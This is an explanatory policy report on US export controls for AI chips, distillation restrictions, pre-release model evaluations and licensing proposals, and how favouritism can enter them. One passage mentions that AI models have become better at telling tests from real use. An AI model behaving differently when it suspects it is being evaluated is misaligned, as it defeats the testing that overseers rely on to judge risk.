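# Chip, distillation and evaluation controls on frontier AI, and the risk of favouritism

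## What the three controls are and where favouritism can enter

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems about as capable as the best that currently exist. Governments, especially the US government, now restrict them at three points. Export rules limit who may buy or rent the specialised chips that supply compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model. Restrictions on distillation aim to stop one developer from training its model on the outputs of another's. Before release, officials or outside testers run capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and the results can delay the release or limit who gets access.

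Each control has a serious stated purpose. The United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022 to slow the technological and above all the military progress of rivals, chiefly China. Distillation controls are meant to stop competitors from copying, for a fraction of the price, the abilities of a model that cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Evaluation controls respond to the risk that a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. But each control also gives someone the power to decide who may proceed, and whoever holds that power can use it unequally. Favouritism here means treating like cases differently because of who the party is, without a reason that the rule's purpose supports.

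### From chips to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building a frontier model. Developers first gather and clean text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, while an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to reduce its errors. In post-training, they refine the model with worked examples, human ratings and problems whose answers a computer can check, alternating this with tests until the model does what they want. They then add a chat window, filters and other software, and release the product. They may publish the weights for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model), or keep them on their own servers and let customers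 send requests through an interface called an API.

Chip controls affect a model both during pre-training and after release, since every answer it gives also uses chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that most AI compute already went to running models rather than training them. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, sometimes in another country. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its computing access abroad. This is only the company's forecast, but it gives an idea of how much whoever holds the chips can help or hinder a developer by granting or withholding access.

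Controls on distillation act on the post-training of a rival's model. They apply through the API, where the rival collects the outputs it wants. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, because it needs an existing capable teacher model. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can spread advanced abilities cheaply, even from models whose weights stay secret. Evaluation comes last, between the end of training and release. This timing matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

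The controls also differ in how much they leave to judgement. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute suits regulation because chips are physical, so inspectors can find the data centres that house them, sellers can refuse to supply them, and anyone can count them and measure their speed. Few firms supply them. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone built the lithography machines on which TSMC relied. Information is much harder to control, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

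A developer that suspects distillation has to work out who is behind the requests and why they are sending them. For evaluators, the uncertainty is in the test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release do not reliably predict risk in real use, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Two competent examiners can interpret the same score differently, and whoever settles the matter has discretion, which is the freedom a rule leaves an official to decide a case either way.

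### Leverage

The value of that discretion depends on leverage, the ability to change what another firm or state does by granting or withholding something it needs. *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), is a widely used account of leverage in a connected economy. It starts with how networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect to whichever member already has the most connections, so over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic, even if nobody planned it. Banks founded SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages, in 1973 to cut costs and replace slow, insecure telex. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did, and governments could use it to exert pressure.

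A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs legal or physical control of the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that control. In their cases, the second requirement helps explain why the United States could do more with SWIFT than with the internet. Together with its allies, it could both monitor SWIFT messages and shut banks out. Over the internet, it could compel companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting another country off.

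Liberal theorists such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected a milder outcome, in which dependence runs both ways and imbalances shrink as other hubs appear. AI offers evidence for each view. The chip supply chain closely fits the picture of hubs, and US export law supplies the domestic institutions, although the US has reason to seek other governments' help because TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands. But China responded to the American controls with its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking, and Farrell, in *The Weaponized World Economy*, now describes a world in which other powers have chokepoints too.

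Pressure also gives its target a reason to find alternatives. Sastry and colleagues noted the concern that chip controls would speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, and the reply that China was pursuing it long before 2022. Alternatives to American models already exist. By mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for roughly 61 per cent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests to different models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Users can download the leading Chinese models and run them anywhere, so an American order could not switch them off.

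Firms also have leverage. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the concept for any "actor" that exploits its position in a network, and a company can be one. The developer of a closed model can monitor API requests and suspend customers. American developers set different access rules. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* notes that Google permits its services in Hong Kong on terms that ban distillation, while OpenAI restricts access there.

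Companies also put pressure on governments. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers to submit models for testing but invokes no statute that could compel them, so the government needs their cooperation. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* cites press reports that cutting the planned period of government access from 90 days to 30 was critical in winning over a sceptical industry.

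### Five decisions

The ministry or company that runs such a control must decide where to set the threshold, whom the rule covers, who gets an exemption, on what condition or at what price, and against whom to enforce the rule. Favouritism can enter any of these decisions.

Although a threshold names no company, its drafters often know whose products fall on either side of it. US chip rules have used a measure of computing speed called total processing performance, and a small change in the threshold can open or close a market to a particular chip. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had crossed that threshold when Sastry and colleagues wrote a few months later, so the rule spared every product then on sale. The drafters had a good reason for this, since they were aiming at more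 powerful future systems, and outsiders could check the number. By contrast, the details of the benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 are classified, so a developer may be unable to tell whether its model and a competitor's were held to the same standard.

Coverage means which parties a control applies to. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the Atlantic Council pointed out that in July 2026 export law did not stop American developers from serving their subsidiaries in Singapore. A parent company could therefore get through a subsidiary what it might not be able to get directly. A government can also single out one company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, in an unpublished letter that it needed licences before any foreigner could use its two newest models.

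Some exemptions follow from the purpose of a rule. The 2022 chip controls exempted consumer chips, such as those for gaming, because the controls targeted data centres. By contrast, Executive Order 14409 provides early access for "trusted partners", whom developers and the government select together, but gives no criteria for selecting them. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to approach the agencies and position themselves for this status. Without criteria, good connections to the people who decide become an advantage in themselves.

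A condition on exports does not always serve the purpose of the rule. If an exporter lets inspectors count its chips every quarter, smuggling becomes less likely. Paying the treasury a share of its sales does not make the chips any less dangerous, though the public may gain in some other way. Costly conditions also favour rich applicants, and an agency that offers terms to only one firm has in effect exempted that firm from the rule.

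Enforcement is the hardest of the five to observe, because agencies rarely announce cases they decide not to bring. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, relays reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department reportedly paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls. The reports give the order of events but do not show whether the contact caused the pause.

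### The test of like cases

A reader can test any of the five decisions for favouritism by comparing how the authority treated two cases alike in the risk that the rule addresses, and checking whether a stated reason consistent with the rule's purpose explains any difference.

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each apply for a licence to ship 10,000 identical chips to a data centre in the same third country, under a rule meant to keep such chips from a hostile army. Their customers, security and records are equally good. Alder gets its licence in three weeks, while Birch is still waiting after nine months.

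Suppose the agency explains that Alder accepted quarterly inspections and Birch refused them. Inspections make diversion less likely, so the reason fits the purpose, provided the agency offered both firms the same terms. Suppose instead that the agency cites Alder's promise to build a factory at home. The factory may be good for the country, but it does nothing to keep chips from the hostile army, so the decision fails the test. It is also favouritism if only Alder could get that bargain, because of who Alder is. If Birch could have got its licence by making the same promise, the agency is trading licences for factories with any willing firm, which is a different fault. If the agency gives no reason, that justifies asking questions but not concluding that it showed favouritism.

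Most disputes will be over the first step. Few firms work at the frontier, and no two are alike in every way. Someone defending a decision can therefore nearly always name a difference between them, but that difference matters only if it is relevant to the risk.

Regulatory capture, in which firms shape a rule or its enforcement for their own benefit, overlaps with favouritism, but either can occur without the other. If the largest developers persuaded a government to require a $50 million battery of tests for every model, the rule would treat all firms alike and still keep small competitors out of the market. An official who delays a licence to punish a critic shows favouritism even if no firm has captured the regulator. An essay in Just Security argues that the two go together under Executive Order 14409, because the White House can reward allies while the leading developers help to write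 the framework and entrench themselves. The argument rests on the text of the order and the administration's conduct in other fields, and the essay concedes that the order may come to nothing. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

Discretion can be proper because fixed thresholds go out of date. As algorithms improve, developers get more out of the same chips, so a threshold that caught dangerous models one year may miss them the next, and an official with no room for judgement would have to allow them. Keeping test questions secret can also be justified, since a developer that knew every question in a test of hacking ability could train its model to score just below the limit. Such discretion is legitimate when the official bases decisions on the risk and would decide the same way for any other firm in the same position.

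Even a clear failure of the test shows only that two parties fared differently without a good stated reason, and doesn't establish a motive. An understaffed agency produces long delays more or less at random, and sometimes the applicant who waits longest will happen to be one the government dislikes. The file may contain intelligence that officials cannot publish. Outsiders also get a skewed picture, because firms that lose have more reason to complain in public than firms that win have to boast. A company's lawyer who telephones an agency may be passing on a threat, an offer or a relevant fact. Establishing a motive takes other evidence, such as internal messages, a departure from the agency's own procedure, or an official explanation that changes after the first one is discredited.

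## 2022 to January 2025: chip rules, from performance limits to country quotas

The United States began with chips because they are the easiest input to frontier AI to count and withhold, and few firms make them. Sastry and colleagues add that chip output cannot rise quickly when demand does. A buyer Nvidia turns away cannot easily find a substitute the following year, because a rival chip of the same quality would probably also need TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. Large training runs also draw too much power to hide easily, so a government that controls chips can see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems they build and when.

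In 27 months BIS went from restricting fast chips bound for one country to setting quotas for most of the world. Its stated aim was broad from the start. In a briefing on the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) cited National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, who had argued that the United States should stop settling for a relative advantage in advanced chips and keep "as large of a lead as possible". This aim affects any later judgement of favouritism because it constrains officials less than a narrow one would. If a rule exists only to keep chips from an army, officials need a particular reason to refuse a hospital, but if it exists to maximise a national lead, they can justify refusing almost any buyer in the rival country.

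### How US law reaches chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods made abroad if American technology played a specified part in their production.

The rule covers an advanced chip only if it meets both a product test and a destination test. A chip that exceeds the US performance limits meets the product test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as a controlled design program. It also meets the test if it comes from a plant in which a "major component", which can be a single etching machine, is itself the direct product of such technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American equipment, so in practice the product test covers nearly every chip that matters for frontier AI.

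Suppose a British company designs an AI chip above the limits, a Taiwanese plant makes it with American etching machines, and a firm in Shanghai orders a thousand. The seller needs a licence from BIS, even though no American designs, ships or buys the chips. The plant has a strong reason to respect the licence requirement because it will keep needing American machines, spare parts and software.

BIS expanded the rule by widening its destination test. In October 2022 the test covered chips bound for China. A year later BIS extended it to several dozen countries, and in January 2025 to any location worldwide. The United States based its jurisdiction on the same technology throughout, and each new rule covered more of the sales that this technology allowed it to control.

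### The limits of 2022

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered chips, the computers that contain them, and equipment for making them. It restricted a chip only if the chip exceeded two limits at once. One was 4,800 on an early version of the performance measure described below. The other was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). Transfer rate matters because training splits the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly share results.

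The chip controls applied only to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), officials were to deny licences by default, except for chipmaking items going to users in China with headquarters in the United States. So the first rule already treated buyers in China differently depending on the nationality of their parent company. There is a security argument for that, since an American parent is subject to American law, but it also protected American companies' existing investments.

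The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 7 October and put the chip controls into effect on 21 October. Companies complained that they had too little time and too little say. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, through which industry experts advise it, and that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule was too broad and that Chinese products would replace American ones.

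Nvidia kept selling to China by modifying its chips to fall outside the rule. Its A100 exceeded both limits, so it offered China the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It did much the same with its next generation, selling the H800 in place of the H100. Both sales were lawful because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits. By October 2023 BIS had concluded that some chips the rule didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did.

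### Total processing performance and performance density

The second rule dropped the transfer rate and relied on processing power. It defined total processing performance (TPP) as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these steps make up most of the computation in a neural network. The formula doubles this rate because manufacturers count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. In the rule's own example, a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers has a TPP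 of 4,800 in both cases.

Two technical notes specify which performance figure to use, so sellers cannot choose the one that suits them. If a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest counts. The rate must be the one for dense matrices, in which the chip processes every entry, because many brochures advertise a rate about twice as high that applies only when the chip can skip half the entries.

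If BIS had limited only TPP, a buyer could have got around the rule by connecting many small chips. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. A small chip can have a high performance density even if its TPP is modest.

The Bureau of Industry and Security then sorted chips into two bands. The upper band covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower band covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to below 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to below 5.92. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 fell outside both bands if they were not designed or marketed for data centres.

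Nvidia's published specifications for two chips show how this works. The H100 was its leading AI chip when the rule appeared, and the company designed the H20 for China afterwards.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations a second, dense (trillions) | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP (the line above times 8) | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Chip area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Under the 2023 rule | Upper band | In neither band |

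The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold for the upper band. The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density is slightly below the 3.2 that would have put it in the lower band anyway. Nvidia plainly designed the H20 to stay just under these limits.

### What the number settled and what it left open

Anyone with a chip's data sheet, including a competitor, journalist or customs officer, could calculate its TPP. The result did not depend on who made the chip, and BIS could not tighten the limit for one company without publishing a change that applied to all of them. Any firm with the engineers to do it could design a chip just under the limit, so the H20 may be evidence that the limit was poorly placed, but it is not evidence of favouritism.

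TPP also doesn't measure memory. The H20 has more memory than the standard H100 and reads it faster, which helps a great deal in running a finished model. BIS was mainly concerned with training when it drafted the rule. As developers came to use more of their compute to run models, the H20 became more valuable than one would expect from its TPP.

The choice of limits was open to influence. BIS reported that after October 2022 it had "engaged extensively" with its advisory committees to revise the chip parameters. It had good reason to, since the government doesn't design chips and a badly drafted formula would restrict the wrong products. But this also gave firms with products near the limits a chance to argue about where to set them. The published rule records 43 public comments on 78 topics, so outsiders can at least read those arguments, though conversations in the committees are harder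 to follow.

Once a chip fell into a band, the seller depended on officials' judgement. Officials started with a presumption of refusal or approval, but could decide otherwise. They presumed refusal for China and the other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS also began to require licences for many other countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, because it had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. For these countries, officials presumed approval unless the buyer's parent company had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country.

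A licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing allowed companies to export chips in the lower band to China, along with consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the fastest gaming cards. The exporter had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping, so that BIS and other agencies could evaluate the risk to national security. The exporter received a confirmation number if no agency objected, and otherwise could not use the exception. The rule barred military users but set no other test for objections, so two exporters of similar chips could get different answers without learning why.

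In January 2025 BIS revised the form for these notices. Exporters now had to report the chip's memory bandwidth, how they marketed it, what licences the buyer had received in the past year, and the size of any cluster it would be used in. These were sensible questions, and the one about memory addressed the weakness the H20 had exposed. But BIS published no limits for any of the answers, so officials could weigh them as they saw fit.

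Published statistics would have made comparison easier. One commenter on the first rule asked that any release of licensing data include applications that were pending, returned without action or approved with restrictive conditions, as well as approvals and refusals. The first three categories are the most useful for studying favouritism, because an agency can hold a firm back for months without refusing its application. BIS replied that the request was somewhat outside the scope of the rule.

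### The Diffusion Rule's country groups

The last and most ambitious of these rules was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or Diffusion Rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, with compliance due from 15 May. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Trump administration announced shortly before that date that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said it would formally rescind the rule in a Federal Register notice and issue a replacement later, and the administration turned to bilateral deals. No exporter ever had to comply with the quotas, so they can be judged only on their text.

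BIS argued that advanced models could help a state's armed forces and intelligence services, support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to produce chemical or biological weapons. It also expected large benefits in health care, education and food supply if trustworthy operators ran the models securely. The rule was meant to let the technology spread to these operators and keep it from others. The agency cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which calls for controls that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and said its three years of published quotas would give industry that predictability.

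The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required a licence or an exception for every export of an upper-band chip, whatever the destination. How it treated each export depended on which of three groups the buyer's country was in.

The favoured group was the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies with headquarters in this group could import chips into it without a licence or quota after signing a certificate promising not to pass the chips on. The most restricted group was Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. Licence applications for sales to buyers there faced a presumption of denial.

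The remaining countries were in a middle tier, each with a quota. Officials would presume approval until a country had received chips with a combined TPP of 790 million over the years 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse further applications. Washington could raise a country's quota by up to 100 per cent if its government gave assurances. The regulation named the favoured countries but set no criteria for joining them. Its list of governments that had given assurances was empty at publication.

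TPP figures this large mean little on their own. Dividing them by the H100's 15,832 gives a better idea of their size:

| Allowance | TPP (millions) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 | about 1,700 |
| Middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | about 49,900 |
| The same, with government assurances | up to 1,580 | up to about 99,800 |
| Approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 | about 40,000 |
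| The same, 2027 | 5,064 | about 319,900 |

BIS set the quota in total processing performance (TPP) rather than number of chips, so a country that bought faster chips would have used it up with fewer of them.

Under a separate exception for small orders, any customer outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, enough for a university or a medium-sized company. The customer certified that it was within the limit, and the exporter sent a copy of the certification to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The exporter also had to give notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not increase its allowance by founding subsidiaries. Small orders did not count towards a country's quota, because BIS counted only licensed chips.

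### Approved data-centre operators

The larger route around the country quota was for data-centre operators to get advance approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as "validated end users". BIS explained in a guidance page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that chips sent to an approved operator did not count against the host country's allowance. Companies with headquarters in the favoured group could seek universal approval, and companies from any country outside the embargoed group could seek national approval.

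Applicants for either form had to meet many security standards. Their computer systems had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for its unclassified cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators had to keep guards on patrol at all hours or install an alarm system with a response time of 15 minutes. They also had to avoid ties to military users, declare Chinese investment above a small amount, and show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from embargoed countries. Most of these requirements directly address theft and diversion. The ban on depending on Chinese equipment also has a security rationale, though it would have given American suppliers a captive market.

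A company with universal approval could build in any country outside the embargoed group after a single application, which BIS was to decide within 30 days where appropriate. Officials could not add their own conditions when granting it. National approval covered only one country. Officials could impose extra requirements based on the location and its risks, and could delay approval until the host government gave assurances. The company also had to provide a list of its current and potential customers and keep its compute under a ceiling that rose each quarter.

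Even under that ceiling, one company with national approval could by 2027 have held more than six times as much compute in a middle-group country as all the unapproved buyers there could have obtained by licence. Most large projects would have relied on BIS approval, and the country quota would have mattered mainly to those who failed to get it.

Companies with universal approval had limits on location instead. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their total AI compute outside the favoured group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 outside the favoured group, including up to 70,000 in a country such as Brazil. That is more than Brazil's entire quota, and a second American company of the same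 size could have put another 70,000 there.

An American operator building in Brazil could hold universal approval, but an Indian operator with identical buildings, guards and software could not, however good its security. BIS could argue that the Indian company answers to a government that has fewer agreements with Washington and might one day order the company to hand over its chips. That concern is legitimate and fits the purpose of the rule, but the rule applied it in advance to every company from a middle-group country and gave them no way to show that it didn't apply to them.

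The danger of diversion less easily explains the requirement that US firms keep half their computing power at home, since a chip in Germany is not obviously more likely to reach China than one in Texas. The requirement makes sense if the aim is the largest possible American lead. It also burdened US firms but not their competitors from allied countries, so the rule did not favour American companies in every respect. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* lists the rule's nationality-based licence exception, with its condition on where companies build computing power, among several familiar tools BIS used.

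### Control of model weights

Chip controls achieve less if someone can send a country a finished model, so the Diffusion Rule also restricted model weights, for the first time. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would presumptively deny licences for recipients headquartered outside the favoured group. Companies headquartered within the group could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met the security standards. Customers anywhere could still use these models through an API, unless other controls applied, because API access did not export the weights.

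A second foreign direct product rule extended this to developers abroad. If a company trained a model in a data centre with controlled chips, US law treated the weights as a product of those chips. A French developer that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed to check US rules before sending the weights to Singapore.

Published weights were exempt, and their capability affected which closed models were controlled. A closed model was also exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. Suppose the best open-weight model performed as well as a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that would then have been exempt, even those above 10²⁶. Restricting them would have achieved little when anyone could download an equally capable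 model. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened American controls by publishing a strong model. Officials would also have had to compare models on "widely used benchmarks", giving developers a strong incentive to argue about which ones to use.

### Who held compute, who gained and who objected

How tight the quotas were depends on how much compute others had. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI computing systems. In early 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance, China about 15 per cent and all other countries about 10 per cent. These shares are rough, because the sample covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total and Chinese systems are harder to find. Private companies owned around 80 per cent of the sample's performance, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The largest system, the American developer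 xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, about four times the basic quota for a middle-group country over three years.

The rule would have helped close allies and large US cloud companies. Close allies could buy without limit while their neighbours could not. Large US cloud companies could meet the security standards more easily than smaller ones, did not have to apply country by country, and had overseas allowances that grew with their total compute. For a company with the equivalent of more than about 713,000 H100s, the 7 per cent limit for a single country was higher than the basic national quota. Only a handful of firms could hope to own that many.

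These companies did not necessarily want the rule or write it. Microsoft publicly opposed the quotas in February 2025, even though it would have been among the companies best placed to gain universal approval. Its president, Brad Smith, argued that the quotas would push customers in middle-group countries towards Chinese suppliers, and urged the new administration to keep the security standards but drop the numerical limits. Microsoft evidently valued a larger market more than a protected position.

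On the day the rule was published, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained that the outgoing administration had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. He said the rule would restrict technology already common in gaming computers and weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Nvidia had more to lose than anyone, since limiting how many chips a country could buy also limited how many Nvidia could sell there. The complaint about secrecy is partly fair, because BIS issued an interim final rule and asked for comments afterwards. But the law allowed BIS to do this, and companies had four months to comment before they had to comply.

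The European Union's grievance was that only ten of its 27 members were in the favoured group. Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, all NATO allies of the United States, were in the middle group with countries that had no alliance with Washington. The European Commission said in January 2025 that it was concerned about restrictions on some member states, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Goods move freely across the single market's internal borders, which made the division awkward and may explain why BIS worried about some members' ability to stop chips from being sent elsewhere. The division is the weakest part of the rule on the test of like cases, because the regulation applied the same quota to Poland as to states with much weaker export controls, and no published measure showed why Spain belonged in one group and Portugal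 in the other.

Anthropic supported the framework but wanted part of it to be stricter. In its April 2025 statement, *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, it asked BIS to lower the limit for small orders in middle-group countries. It pointed out that a buyer there could obtain about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without review, and argued that smugglers could set up several companies that each stayed below the limit. The clause about parent companies would not stop smugglers who hid the companies' ownership, since BIS would rely largely on the buyers' own certificates. Anthropic also proposed letting middle-group countries with strong data-centre security get more chips.

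Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's accounts of smuggling as tall tales. Both firms had a commercial interest in the outcome. A lower limit would have reduced Nvidia's sales, while Anthropic rents its compute from American cloud companies and competes with developers who might have bought those chips. A lower limit would have made smuggling harder, but it would also have required more universities and small companies to apply for licences, the process in which officials had the most discretion. The merits of the proposal depend on what share of small buyers are fronts and whether BIS had the staff to review the extra applications.

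## 2023 and 2024: proposals to license frontier models, and the objection of capture

In 2023 a debate began over whether American developers should need their government's permission to train or release a powerful model. The limit of 10²⁶ operations that the Diffusion Rule later set for model weights had already appeared in that debate. Chip licences determine who can obtain chips, while a model licence would have let officials decide what a company could do with chips it already had.

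### The proposal as first made

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the academic Gary Marcus, as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He wanted companies to test them internally and externally before release and to publish the results. He also wanted a broad range of experts to write the safety standards and keep them up to date.

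At the hearing he went further and proposed a new agency to license large models, according to Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*. The law firm Pillsbury lists three Democratic senators and one Republican, Lindsey Graham, as supporters of a federal agency. Quartz also noted that a company expecting regulation benefits from welcoming it and helping to shape it.

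*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, set out the proposal in detail. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, and also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all endorsed every claim. The paper gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning during training, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and abilities spread quickly. For example, when Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week.

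A licence on this model would involve five steps:

1. Standards. Developers, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives agree on safety practices, which the law may later make binding.
2. Registration. Developers tell the regulator about their large training projects, and the regulator can audit them and protect whistleblowers.
3. Evaluation. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably it does what its users intend. Outside experts repeat the scrutiny.
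4. Approval. The regulator grants a licence if the developer has met the standards.
5. Enforcement. The regulator can publish violations, impose fines or withdraw the licence, and the developer retests the model as new uses emerge.

Anderljung and colleagues sketched four ways evaluation results could decide whether and how a model is released. A model with no severe risk faces no extra restrictions. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer limits who receives the weights and monitors the model closely, perhaps for a year. A model with both dangerous and safe uses needs safeguards such as identity checks on customers. Their example is an assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them. If a severe risk remains despite such measures, the developer does not release the model.

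"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) considered requiring a licence to release a model, as with medicines, and also to develop one, as with experimental aircraft, because thieves can steal a model before its release. But it described licensing as suitable only for the highest-risk activities and potentially excessive for the models of 2023. An official who can refuse a release has great leverage over the developer, who has already paid for the training.

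Congress has not created such a licence, and *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) stresses that the executive order of June 2026 expressly avoids creating one. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that US agencies would need new legislation to introduce such a licence, and that ordinary rule-making might be too slow for AI. They think courts would probably accept an approval system under the First Amendment if it had proper procedural safeguards. They also think restrictions on release are unlikely to raise equal-protection questions. If so, a developer that believed officials had singled it out would have to rely mainly on administrative law.

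### Why training compute was the first trigger

A regulator that licenses development has to know which projects the rule covers before the models exist and can be tested. Developers plan the number of training operations in advance, so Anderljung and colleagues offered 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold. This measure is simple and objective, and more compute generally produces broader abilities. It also tracks the developer's ability to pay for compliance, since by their estimate a run of that size would cost about $100 million or more in compute alone.

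A standard approximation for training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the network's weights, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Only active parameters count because many models send each token through just part of the network.

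Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The table applies the same formula to two models whose developers published the necessary figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
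| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

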